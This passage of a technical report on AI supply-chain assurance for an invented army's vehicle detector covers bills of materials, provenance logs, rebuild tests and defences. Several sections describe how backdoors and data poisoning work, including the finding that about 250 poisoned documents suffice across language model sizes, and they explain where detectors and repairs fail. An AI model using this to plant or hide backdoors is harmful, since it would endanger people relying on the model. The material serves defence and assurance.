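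In the reply, Brown and colleagues also judged the cost of writing a complete bill of materials by hand "prohibitive" for all but trivial systems, partly because outside companies hold some of the necessary information. Mature automatic tools could reduce the cost per system to almost nothing, but developing them would cost an estimated $2 million to $4 million. A database of known weaknesses in models and training processes would cost about as much again. Trail of Bits wrote in its public summary, *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, that practical tools for tracing data automatically were "still years away".

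### The retreat to a "baseball card"

Other companies were more worried about their trade secrets. Bang had anticipated this in August 2023, when he called AI bills of materials "critical" in Breaking Defense's *The Army wants to use AI BOMs to ‘catch up’ to China* (2023) but asked for industry's views. He promised companies that "we're not going to reverse engineer it to put you out of business", according to C4ISRNET's *US Army seeks industry input on AI bill of materials* (2023).

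The promise did not satisfy them, and on 22 April 2024 Bang told reporters that the Army would ask for an "AI summary card" instead of an AI bill of materials. *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (Demarest, 2024) reports that Bang compared it to a baseball card, with statistics about the algorithm, its intended use and similar facts. Bang described the card as less detailed and less threatening to companies' intellectual property. The Army does not appear to have published a template.

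The companies had reason to object, because a list of data suppliers, processing steps and training settings could help a competitor, and an Army promise not to copy a product does not prevent leaks. Cost was also a problem. Demarest cites Government Accountability Office figures showing that the Army had at least 230 AI projects at the time. If Brown and colleagues were right about the cost of writing bills by hand, many suppliers would have had to leave fields blank, guess or stop bidding. Any supplier can fill in a card, and a card may be enough for a low-risk tool.

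The Army gave up a lot of traceability for targeting models by accepting a short card with a model's purpose and test scores. If a dataset turns out to be bad, the card does not help anyone find the versions trained on it. At the April briefing, Patel was still asking "how was that original model trained, who touched that model", and a short card is unlikely to contain the answers.

The Army planned to make up for some of this itself. Breaking Defense reported that the Army would bring outside algorithms into Linchpin's controlled environment to validate them and, where necessary, retrain them on military data. The Army would then have good records of its own work, but those records would start with the supplier's finished model. A backdoor or badly labelled dataset from before that point could still affect the retrained version.

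An army could keep more of the benefit of a bill of materials without seeing the supplier's secrets if the supplier wrote a full bill, kept it, and gave the army its hash on delivery. If a fault appeared later, the contract would oblige the supplier to show the bill to a small group of cleared investigators, who could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since delivery. A copy held by a neutral third party would protect the army if the supplier went bankrupt. The supplier would still bear the expense of preparing the bill, and the hash would not reveal whether the bill was false when it was written.

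### Attempts to put the requirement into law

Members of Congress have since tried to bring the bill of materials back. In June 2025 a draft of the annual defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act*, would have applied the Defense Department's rules on software bills of materials to AI "to the extent practicable". It defined an AI bill of materials as a record of software components, libraries and dependencies but did not mention training data, so a supplier could have complied without disclosing where that data came from.

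Even this weaker requirement probably did not become law. The act passed in December 2025, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) summarises its section on AI security as requiring a cybersecurity policy and a report by 31 August 2026. The summary does not mention bills of materials. Six months later, a member of the House from Oregon proposed nearly the same rule for the next year's act, which suggests that the earlier one was not in force.

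Her proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), also went much further. It would prohibit the department from signing, renewing or extending any contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submits a machine-readable bill. The contractor would also have to be able to deliver an updated bill within 48 hours of a request. For each dataset, the bill would include at least 12 details, among them the supplier, country of origin, lineage, processing history and an "integrity reference", such as a hash. None of the 12 explicitly covers who labelled the data or by what rules.

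Bynum's amendment would apply the same rule to a targeting model and a tool that sorts repair requests, so the objection about cost is strongest here. It would also create a security problem, because a central collection of bills of materials would show an enemy which components to attack. To address this, the amendment would require guidance on access controls, signatures and secure storage. The House votes on such an amendment only if its Rules Committee allows it, and this one may never have reached a vote.

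### A test of automatic bills of materials

Automatic tools would weaken the objection about cost, and they have improved since 2023. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for secure research environments, where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. The system adds fields to CycloneDX 1.5 for the model's hash, the source of the training data, the hardware and settings in use, and the hash of the results. It also hashes the container, the sealed package of software in which the analysis runs.

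Small programs inside the container fill in these fields before the model loads, while it runs and after it finishes. They also look up each software component in public databases of known vulnerabilities. The system then signs the completed bill. In tests on 17 data-science workflows, about 4% of the vulnerabilities it reported were false matches, and it missed about 9% of the real ones. The time an analyst needed to validate a workflow fell from 110 minutes to 41.

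The researchers also used the bills to rebuild the software at four sites, and report 98.7% fidelity. They reproduced the containers exactly at three sites. Problems arose where a site's security rules blocked outgoing requests to look up hashes, so the researchers suggested keeping an internal copy of the lookup service. A military network with no outside connection would also need an internal copy.

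These results are encouraging for software but provide much less evidence about training data. The 98.7% measures whether the recorded software could be installed again. Nobody retrained a model to see whether the listed data produced it. The validation script printed in the paper would accept a bill with no training data source and no signature. The printed example also calls the model's component type "ai-model", while CycloneDX 1.5 uses "machine-learning-model", so a standard checker would probably reject it. The tests took place under controlled conditions and did not involve a military system.

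### Following a single training image

A bill of materials usually describes whole datasets. To find out whether a particular image influenced a model, an army would need records for each image. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, a system that creates these records. It records whether each image was for training or testing, when the training software used it, and which version of the model resulted.

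FG-Trac protects these logs by arranging them in a Merkle tree. It hashes every log entry, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. An auditor can check one entry among a million with about 20 other hashes, without seeing the rest of the log. FG-Trac stores the root on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can secretly rewrite. An army could get similar protection by giving the root to an office that does not run the pipeline.

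FG-Trac also estimates how much one training image affected the model's output on another image. At several checkpoints during training, it calculates each image's gradient, which shows how the weights would have to change to reduce the model's error on that image. It then multiplies the two gradients together, number by number, and adds up the results:

influence of image A on image B = sum over checkpoints of (gradient for A · gradient for B)

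A positive score means that training on A tended to help the model with B, and a negative score means it tended to hurt. In one test, a picture of a deer scored about 9 to 12 for the deer pictures it helped most, and around −1.6 for some pictures of frogs, cats and horses.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on a small image classifier and on a more complex model that predicts autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from brain scans and personal data. Accuracy hardly changed:

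| Test | Accuracy without and with FG-Trac | Time per pass through the data | Size of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 small photographs | 76.4% and 76.2% | 9.31 s, rising to 9.47 s | 1.2 GB |
| Brain scans of 871 people (autism) | 82.0% and 82.0% | 0.53 s, rising to 1.31 s | 1.1 GB |
| Brain scans of 582 people (attention deficit) | 82.4% and 82.7% | 0.28 s, rising to 0.83 s | 0.5 GB |

FG-Trac added less than 2% to training time for the photographs, but training took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long for the brain scans. It is hard to tell which figure would be closer for a large vehicle detector, because FG-Trac added less than a second to each pass in the brain-scan tests. Using the finished models took almost no extra time, since FG-Trac runs during training.

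The log should need little storage. The photograph test used about 200 bytes per image per pass, so 100 passes through the detector's 200,000 images would need about 4 GB. Calculating the influence scores could be much more demanding, because comparing 100 missed vehicles with every training image at five checkpoints would take 100 million comparisons, each involving every weight in the model. An army could therefore log every image and calculate scores only when it investigates a fault.

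In all three tests, the researchers could reconstruct the full history of every image or patient, and the recomputed roots matched the stored ones. But FG-Trac depends on the people running the pipeline to leave logging switched on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop an operator from suppressing entries before the system stores the root, and they suggest secure hardware as a future solution. An army that does not trust its supplier can therefore rely on detailed logs only as far as it controls the computers that write them.

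### Finding every model trained on a mislabelled batch

Suppose the invented army has fielded its detector at 60 ground stations, and analysts notice that it often misses parked trucks. They trace the problem to batch C2, the 12,000 images from the commercial supplier's subcontractor, which made up 6% of the original training data. The subcontractor's labelling guide covered only moving vehicles, so its staff left every parked vehicle as background.

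The army had checked 1,000 randomly chosen training images before accepting the model, and about 60 of them would have come from this batch. The checkers missed the problem because they compared each label with the supplier's own guide, and the labels matched it. The hashes and signatures were also valid.

The army now needs to know which versions of the detector are affected. Its records show what went into each one:

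| Version | What went into it | Ground stations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Own and allied images | 10 |
| 1.1 | All 200,000 original images, including batch C2 | 8 |
| 1.2 | Version 1.1 and 5,000 snow images | 4 |
| 1.2 compact | Version 1.2, converted for slower processors | 12 |
| 1.3 | Own, allied and computer-generated images, and 5,000 desert images | 26 |

A search for versions that list batch C2 directly would find only version 1.1, at eight stations. But version 1.2 began with the weights of version 1.1, and the compact version is a copy of 1.2, so both inherited the fault. The query has to follow the chain to its end. In SQL, the standard language for databases, it could look like this, where each row of the table `made_from` links a product to one of its ingredients:

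```sql
CREATE VIEW affected AS
WITH RECURSIVE found(id) AS (
  SELECT product FROM made_from
  WHERE ingredient = 'batch C2'
  UNION
  SELECT m.product FROM made_from m
  JOIN found f ON m.ingredient = f.id
)
SELECT id FROM found;
```

The first half finds everything made directly from batch C2. The second half finds everything made from those products, and repeats until nothing new turns up. The result is versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2 compact. A second query finds the stations that run them:

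```sql
SELECT station, version, last_confirmed
FROM installed
WHERE version IN (SELECT id FROM affected);
```

This returns 24 stations, with the date each last confirmed its version. A station that has been out of contact for weeks may have changed versions since then, so the army also has to contact any station whose entry is old. The army should also run the first query on its test sets. If the test images were labelled under the same guide, the detector would not have been penalised for missing parked trucks, and its measured recall would be too high. A search for other batches labelled under that guide would show whether the problem extends beyond C2.

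The army warns the 24 stations at once that the detector may miss parked vehicles, and has analysts search the imagery until a replacement arrives. Some stations may be able to return to version 1.0 if it performs well enough in their conditions. Relabelling batch C2 at one minute per image takes 200 hours of work. The army then retrains and retests the affected versions, signs the new ones and removes the old ones from the approved list, so that stations can no longer load them. It can also run the corrected model on stored imagery to look for vehicles that the old one missed.

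If the army had logs for each image, it could check whether the labels caused the problem. It would take an image of a parked truck that the detector missed, label it correctly and calculate the influence of each training image on that example. Strongly negative scores for many images in batch C2 would support that explanation.

Without the `made_from` records, the army would know that the batch was bad but not which versions contained it. It could rule out any version it could prove was older than the batch, but would have to treat the rest as suspect. Investigators could hash the 12,000 images and look for matches in any surviving training folders, but the hashes would not match if the training software had resized or compressed the images. They could also test each version on correctly labelled images of parked vehicles. Low recall would be a good reason to withdraw a version, though high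 recall would not prove it was free of the batch.

If the list of installations were missing too, someone would have to contact or visit all 60 stations, hash the model on each one and compare the hashes with those of the known versions. If nobody could tell which images came from the subcontractor, the army would have to check the labels on all 200,000, which would take more than 3,300 hours at one minute per image.

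## Replicability: rebuilding a model and checking it for tampering

The most direct way to check whether a supplier's record is true is to train the model again from that record and compare the result with the delivered model. Hashes and signatures cannot show this. An army also needs other checks, because if the training data is bad, a faithful rebuild will be bad too.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a result

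Repeating a run means the same team trains the model again with the same data, code and computers. The scores will differ slightly, and the differences show how much of any result is due to chance. Reproducing a result means a different team, working from the records on its own computers, gets a result within that normal variation. This is evidence that the records are complete and accurate. Replicating a result means deliberately changing something, such as the data or the code, and finding that the conclusion still holds. For the hypothetical vehicle detector, engineers could train the same design on images from another region and check whether it still finds 90% of vehicles.

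Writers use "reproducible" and "replicable" inconsistently. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026), a study of published defences for machine-learning models, calls a defence "reproducible" if the original code and data give the reported results, and "replicable" if it gives consistent results with different data or modified code. By these definitions, an army that rebuilds a model from its records is testing reproducibility, although the TORC literature uses "replicability" for this test. A contract should therefore describe the test it requires rather than rely on either word.

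### Why retraining gives different weights

Training begins with random weights. The software then shuffles the images, and often crops or flips them at random to vary the training data. These choices come from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If the supplier recorded every seed, a second team can repeat the choices exactly.

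The arithmetic can still differ. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them matters. For example, a computer that keeps only four digits rounds 1000 plus 0.4 back to 1000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1001. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Each difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences grow.

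Sharma and colleagues also name different hardware, small changes between software library versions, and undocumented data preparation as causes. They counted a defence as reproduced if its score came within 3% of the published one, a difference they considered typical between runs.

Two detectors can have no weights in common and still find nearly the same vehicles, so a team that rebuilds a model normally compares its behaviour, rather than its weights, with the original's.

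This variation fits badly with rules written for ordinary software. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, by Werner, Schumeg and colleagues at the Army centre that develops armaments, describes the problem. The military's system-safety standard calls for controls on a program's requirements, design, code and testing to make the finished product fully deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. A trained detector with fixed weights can come close to that, but repeating the training produces a slightly different detector. Safety staff therefore have to treat each retrained version as a new product and test it again.

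### What identical weights would cost

A team can sometimes remove all of the variation, but it has to fix every seed, use the same type and number of processors, install the same library versions and switch off routines that can change the order of arithmetic operations between runs. The common training libraries have a setting that switches these routines off, but the repeatable replacements are often slower. Some operations have no repeatable version, so an engineer has to rewrite those steps.

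To rebuild a detector eight years after it was trained, an army would need working processors of the same type and software that may no longer receive security updates. The supplier would have to accept the same restrictions, though a large supplier may train on thousands of processors that it regularly replaces.

In return, the army would get a simple test that needs no statistics. If the rebuilt file has the same hash as the delivered one, the recorded process almost certainly produced the delivered file. That could be worth the expense for a small model that helps to choose targets. But a single repeatable run does not show whether its seed was lucky, so the team should also train with several other seeds.

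### Models that users cannot rebuild

Some suppliers keep the model on their own computers, so the user sends in an image or a question and receives only the answer. Without the weights, data or training code, the user cannot rebuild the model or even compute its hash. The supplier could replace the model without any visible change to the interface.

An army that uses such a model can still send it a fixed set of test images every day and investigate any change in the answers. The contract can require the supplier to keep a named version available and let independent inspectors rebuild it on the supplier's premises. If the supplier refuses, the army has evidence of how the model behaves on the test images but none of how it was made. That may be enough for using the model to sort repair requests, but it is weak support for using it to choose targets.

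A similar problem affects models that an army can only partly rebuild. If the hypothetical detector began as a general image model from another company, the army may be able to repeat the later training on drone images, but not the company's original training. Any fault in that base model would then be present in both the delivered detector and the rebuild.

### Setting a tolerance from five rebuilds

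The invented army originally required a rebuilt model to come within one percentage point of the delivered model's recall. It chose that figure before it knew how much recall varies between runs. Suppose its engineers now train the detector five times from the records, with different seeds, and test each version on the same 2,000 vehicles:

| Rebuild | Vehicles found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 0.904 |
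| 2 | 1,818 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 1,824 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 1,830 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 1,840 | 0.920 |

The average is 0.912 and the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, is 0.006. The army wants to know where one more honest build would probably fall, which statisticians call a prediction interval. For n rebuilds, the formula is:

prediction interval = average ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

The factor t comes from a standard table and accounts for estimating the spread from only a few runs. For five runs and 95% confidence, t is 2.776, so the interval is 0.912 ± 0.018, or about 0.894 to 0.930.

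A delivered model with a recall of 0.880 is well outside this interval. If the supplier had built it from the same records, a score that far from the average would occur less than 1% of the time. The score could have many innocent explanations, so it does not prove tampering. The army would first check that it had tested the right file, with the same image size and score threshold for drawing a box. It would then ask whether the supplier had left out some data, stopped training early or compressed the model. If none of these explains the gap, the army should reject the model or use one of its own rebuilds.

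An unusually good score needs an explanation too. For example, a delivered model with a recall of 0.950 may have been trained on the test images.

The original tolerance of one point was too strict. With a standard deviation of 0.006, two honest builds would differ by more than a point nearly one time in four. The 3% that Sharma and colleagues allowed would be too generous here, since it would accept a recall of 0.885. A tolerance should come from the measured spread of the particular model, and measuring the spread takes several runs. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.006, the interval would narrow like this:

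| Number of rebuilds | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.3 percentage points |
| 3 | ± 3.0 |
| 5 | ± 1.8 |
| 10 | ± 1.4 |
| 20 | ± 1.3 |

Two rebuilds are almost useless, and there is little reason to run more than about ten. The calculation assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, which five runs are too few to confirm. It also requires testing every model on the same images, because with 2,000 vehicles, the choice of images alone shifts measured recall by about 0.6 points, as much as differences between training runs do.

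If five full training runs cost too much, the army could repeat only parts of one. The supplier would save the weights at 50 points during training. The army would choose a few of these points at random, train from each to the next, and compare the results with the saved weights. Small differences have less time to grow over a short stretch, so the comparison can be stricter. The supplier has to save the files during the original run, so the contract should also require this.

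### A backdoored model can pass

Suppose the delivered detector scores 0.911 but contains the roof-pattern backdoor described earlier. This is almost exactly the rebuilds' average score, so the detector passes, and tightening the tolerance would not change that.

The army's next step depends on how the backdoor got in. If someone altered the weights after training, the army's five rebuilds don't contain it. The army can remove the threat by fielding one of them instead of the delivered file, even if it never detects the backdoor. If the backdoor came from poisoned training images, all five rebuilds learned it from the same images, so they agree with the delivered model.

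A backdoor in a base model could also survive every rebuild. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that organisations which get models from outside suppliers can often see little or nothing of the original data and training. An army in that position has to inspect the data it has and search the finished model for backdoors.

### Checking data before training

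Schumeg and Werner (2023), in *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, want a dataset to be complete and certified before anyone trains a model on it. The slides do not define a certificate, but the project they describe borrowed six measures of data quality from earlier research. Each runs from 0 to 1. Werner and colleagues give the definitions, which would apply to the invented detector roughly as follows:

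| Measure | What it measures | A problem in the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent representation | Whether the same thing always has the same name | Some files say "truck" and others "lorry" |
| Completeness | The share of values that are present | Many images have no date or altitude |
| Feature accuracy | How close the recorded inputs are to the truth | A faulty camera shifts the colours |
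| Target accuracy | How close the labels are to the truth | Parked trucks count as background |
| Uniqueness | The share of samples that are not copies | A supplier delivers the same images twice |
| Target class balance | How evenly the samples cover the classes | Very few images show armoured vehicles |

No single minimum for data quality suits every model, because the harm from a fault depends on the task. Werner and colleagues therefore describe deliberately degrading good data to a chosen quality value and measuring how the system responds. The invented army could change 1%, 2% and 5% of its labels, retrain the model each time and see when recall falls below 90%. It could then use the results to justify the error rate it writes into the contract.

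The timing of the checks also matters. DataEval's *Operational Machine-Learning Lifecycle*, part of the documentation for a data-checking tool, places the search for label errors in the labelling stage. Next, when engineers choose the training and test sets, they check for leakage (test information getting into the training data) and for differences between the two sets.

Hashes find exact duplicates quickly but miss near-copies. Software finds those by turning each image into a short list of numbers that describes its contents, then looking for lists that are almost the same. Drone video is full of near-copies. A drone that films a parked truck for one minute at 30 frames per second produces 1,800 almost identical images. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, the detector can find the truck because it has memorized it, and the test will overstate its recall. The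 army should put all images from a flight in the same set.

The same lists of numbers help find outliers, which are images unlike all the others. An outlier may be a corrupted file, a picture of the wrong subject or a poisoned image, but it may also be the only picture of a rare vehicle. A person should look at outliers before anyone deletes them, or the detector may lose the unusual cases it most needs.

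To look for label errors, engineers can divide the images into five parts, train a model on four and run it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, so that every image gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. A person then rechecks each image for which the model confidently predicted a different label. These images are more likely to be mislabelled than a random sample, so reviewers spend their time where errors are likely.

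The method works even better if engineers leave out one source at a time. This would have caught the mislabelled parked trucks in batch C2, which the army's random check missed. A detector trained only on the army's, the ally's and the computer-generated images would have drawn boxes around those trucks. These boxes would have counted as false alarms under the batch's labels, and their concentration in one batch would have exposed the problem before the detector reached any ground station.

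Differences between sources can also mislead the model even when every label is correct. Suppose nearly all the commercial images contain vehicles and have a slightly blurred edge, while most of the army's own images contain no vehicles. The detector could learn that a blurred edge means a vehicle. Engineers can check for such differences by training a small program to tell which source an image came from. If it succeeds easily, they should compare the sources' cameras, seasons, terrain and share of images with vehicles, and even out any differences that could mislead the detector.

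All these checks work best on faults that affect many images or make an image look odd. Reese and colleagues describe published attacks in which no single poisoned example looks suspicious, and others in which the trigger is an ordinary object already in the picture. A careful attacker would also want to change as few images as possible.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Researchers used to measure the danger of data poisoning as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large models should be safer because they are trained on more text, so an attacker would have to corrupt an enormous amount to reach even 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights).

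The researchers trained each model from scratch on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They used a simple backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

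The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably damaged text, and the increases exceeded 200 at the end of training.

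Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then gave existing chat models additional training on examples that taught them to obey harmful requests after a trigger, mixed with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. One of the chat models was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that they could train only through the supplier's interface, so a customer's own poisoned data can plant a backdoor in a model that the customer never possesses.

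An attacker who can place a few hundred examples is much more plausible than one who controls a thousandth of the internet. But most of the backdoors in the experiments were simple, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later safety training that commercial models receive. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study that poisoned 0.1% of the early training data, where the effects of three of four kinds of attack survived later training.

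The right number for drone images may not be 250, since a vehicle detector has a different design and task, but the figure is still useful for judging the army's sampling plan. If 250 of the 200,000 training images were poisoned, a random check of 1,000 would include none of them about 29% of the time. When it did include one or two, the checkers would still have to recognise them.

*BadDet+* (2026), which presents a stronger backdoor attack on object detectors, calls backdoors in object detection "relatively unexplored" and finds even fewer effective defences. It also cites evidence that detectors trained with computer-drawn triggers respond less reliably to physical ones. This is somewhat reassuring for an army, because a pattern on a roof has to work through dust, shadow and changing camera angles. But attackers can also train for those conditions, as *BadDet+* aims to do.

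### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

The largest public test of backdoor detection is TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. It began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final results in January 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other testers produced large sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and research teams submitted detectors to tell them apart. The testers ran these detectors on models the teams had never seen, in rounds that covered image classification, object detection, language, and cyberattack detection.

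Two approaches did best. One, weight analysis, looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has other models, known to be clean or backdoored, for comparison. If the invented army trusts its data, it could use its five rebuilds as clean examples and plant backdoors in copies of them to get backdoored examples.

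Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably makes the model misbehave, such as a pattern that makes it miss vehicles. If a small change has a large effect on many images, it may be a trigger. The search takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew larger.

Detectors often did well on the kind of model they were built for and poorly on others. The testers took programs from three rounds of image classification, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the other rounds' models. One team's program did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February. Another team improved with each round, and by February its programs also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. Later analysis found that many detectors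 worked on new model designs and data sources, but their performance depended heavily on training settings, such as the number of passes through the data.

Detectors can also do worse on weak backdoors, whose triggers often fail. Most test rounds included only backdoors that worked nearly every time, but an attacker may accept one that works less often. The testers therefore assembled models with weak triggers. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. For models that answer questions about a text, the typical score fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, the four best detectors had all scored 1.0 on the original test, but at least one fell to about 0.5 on the weak triggers. The result for large language models comes from only 12 models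 with weak triggers, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it shows that a detector can score perfectly on one test and poorly on another.

False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models have weaknesses that look like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. A vehicle detector might similarly associate tyre tracks with trucks. An enemy who discovered such a weakness could use it even though nobody planted it, so testers should report these findings rather than discard them as errors.

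### A detector designed for object detection

Much of the early research on backdoors concerned models that give one label to a whole image. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DistScan, a method for models that draw boxes around objects. It targets backdoors that affect every object in a scene at once. Earlier methods often miss these because they look for a trigger that changes one particular class into another.

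An object detector first proposes a large number of overlapping boxes, each with a class and a score, and then removes the duplicates. DistScan counts the classes among the boxes before that removal. In a clean model, the shares should be close to those in the training labels. Wang and colleagues found that planting a backdoor shifts them, even on ordinary images without the trigger. DistScan measures the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical:

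divergence of P and Q = ½ × sum of P × ln(P ÷ M) + ½ × sum of Q × ln(Q ÷ M)

Here P is the share of each class among the boxes, Q is its share among the training labels, M is the average of the two, and each sum covers all the classes. Imagine a version of the invented detector that distinguishes three kinds of vehicle:

| | Trucks | Cars | Armoured vehicles | Divergence from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
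| Training labels | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Boxes from model A | 58% | 31% | 11% | 0.0002 |
| Boxes from model B | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.022 |

Model B's divergence is about 90 times as large as model A's, so the army would investigate model B.

Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on 288 models, using two common detector designs, two public image collections and three kinds of attack. It classified 96.99% of the models correctly on average, about 27 percentage points more than the best earlier method that they could apply. DistScan needs the model's early boxes, a small set of clean images and the number of training labels in each class, but not the model's weights. A bill of materials could include the label counts. DistScan would not work through a supplier's interface that returns only the final boxes.

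The accuracy is probably a best case. For the main results, the researchers set each method's threshold at the value that worked best on the models they were testing, though they also tried setting it from clean models alone. They kept only backdoors that nearly destroyed the detector's performance when the trigger was present, so the results are little evidence about weak ones. The method would not work at all on the invented detector in its original form. That detector has only one class, "vehicle", so the share is always 100% and there is nothing to compare.

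Even an accurate detector gives many false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose an army scans 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, and the scan correctly classifies 97% of each kind. It will probably flag nine or ten of the backdoored models and about 30 clean ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged models would have a backdoor. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model, for example by searching for the trigger or rebuilding it from other data, but not enough to accuse a supplier.

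### Removing backdoors and combining defences

An army that finds a backdoor may want to repair the model, because training a new one takes time. TrojAI's testers scored repairs by multiplying two fractions: the share of the backdoor's success that the repair removed, and the share of normal accuracy that remained. Suppose a repair cuts the success of the roof pattern from 95% to 5% and lowers recall from 0.911 to 0.880. With recall standing in for accuracy, the score is:

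(0.95 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 × 0.880 ÷ 0.911 = 0.92

The detector no longer meets the 90% requirement, and the pattern still hides one vehicle in 20. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains. For a targeting model, it would be safer to find and remove the poisoned data, then retrain from a trusted starting point.

No single defence is sufficient, so an army would naturally want to use several. Sharma and colleagues studied how practical that is. They chose 35 published techniques, which covered poisoning, deliberately misleading inputs, privacy, fairness, proof of ownership and explaining a model's decisions. Then they tried to get them to work:

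| Stage | Techniques left |
|---|---|
| Chosen from the literature | 35 |
| Had public code | 24 |
| Worked with images and not only with tables of data | 20 |
| Ran and gave results that the researchers could confirm | 14 |
| Fitted into a common pipeline | 11 |

The researchers confirmed 40% of the techniques, sometimes after small repairs to old code. Missing code caused about half of the failures, and six techniques had faults the researchers could not fix. An army should ask a supplier to demonstrate any defence it advertises, because a published paper is weak evidence that the software still runs.

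Sharma and colleagues then tested more than 700 combinations of the 11 techniques on a small image classifier. They counted any sizeable change in a technique's performance or the model's accuracy as "interference", including an improvement. Techniques that act before or during training showed interference in more than 95% of their combinations. Combining outlier removal before training with adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately misleading images, improved both defences. Trying to remove backdoors after training conflicted with adversarial training. The order of two steps could also affect the results.

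A supplier may watermark a model to prove ownership. One common method is to train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret pattern, which is technically a backdoor. In the study, this kind of watermark conflicted with backdoor removal after training. An army's scan might also flag it as an attack. Suppliers should therefore have to declare any watermark and show that its pattern cannot affect the mission.

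The study used one collection of small photographs and one small network, and did not test its combinations of defences on an object detector. Its findings about particular pairs of defences may not hold for drone images. An army would have to run its chosen defences together on its own model, then measure recall and repeat the backdoor checks on the final version.

### Which checks catch which threats

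Each check leaves gaps, and some of them overlap:

| Threat | Most useful check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The training record is false or incomplete | Several rebuilds and a prediction interval | A false entry that hardly affects recall |
| Someone alters the weights after training | A hash check if the file was already signed, or use of the army's own rebuild | Tampering on the army's own training computers |
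| A supplier mislabels a whole batch | A model trained on the other sources | A mistake that all the sources share |
| Test images leak into the training data | A search for near-copies, and separation by flight | Different pictures of the same vehicles |
| The model relies on a difference between sources | A comparison of sources, and tests on a source left out of training | A misleading pattern in every source |
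| An attacker poisons a few hundred images | Outlier and label checks, then a backdoor scan | Normal-looking images with a weak or unusual trigger |
| The base model has a backdoor | Trigger inversion and weight analysis | A type of backdoor that the scan's designers never tested |
| A repair leaves part of a backdoor behind | A repeat scan, or retraining from trusted data and weights | A second trigger that nobody has found |
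| A supplier changes a model behind an interface | The same test images every day | A change that affects only other kinds of image |

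## Consumability and replaceability: packaging, delivering and swapping models

A model is useless if the ground station cannot run it, even if it has passed every check for tampering. Its developers usually know details that are not in the file, such as the required image size and software libraries, and a unit at the front may have no way to ask them. A consumable model includes these details in a form that the receiving system can read automatically.

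### What the package has to contain

The model itself should be in a format that does not depend on the tools used to train it. The best-known neutral format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which describes a model as a series of standard mathematical operations plus the weights. Any program that supports those operations can run the model. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,700 tools that support ONNX. It advises developers to plan for the conversion before training starts, because some training software has special operations that do not convert cleanly.

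A supplier can also deliver the model in a container with the libraries it needs. This makes deployment more predictable, but the station must still have the right processor. A container built for a graphics processor will not run properly on a station without one, so a container alone would probably not have been enough to make the Central Command pilot work.

The package also needs a description of what goes in, what comes out, what hardware the model requires and what it is for. For a compact version of the invented detector, the file could look like this:

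```yaml
model: vehicle-detector
version: 1.4-compact
file: detector.onnx
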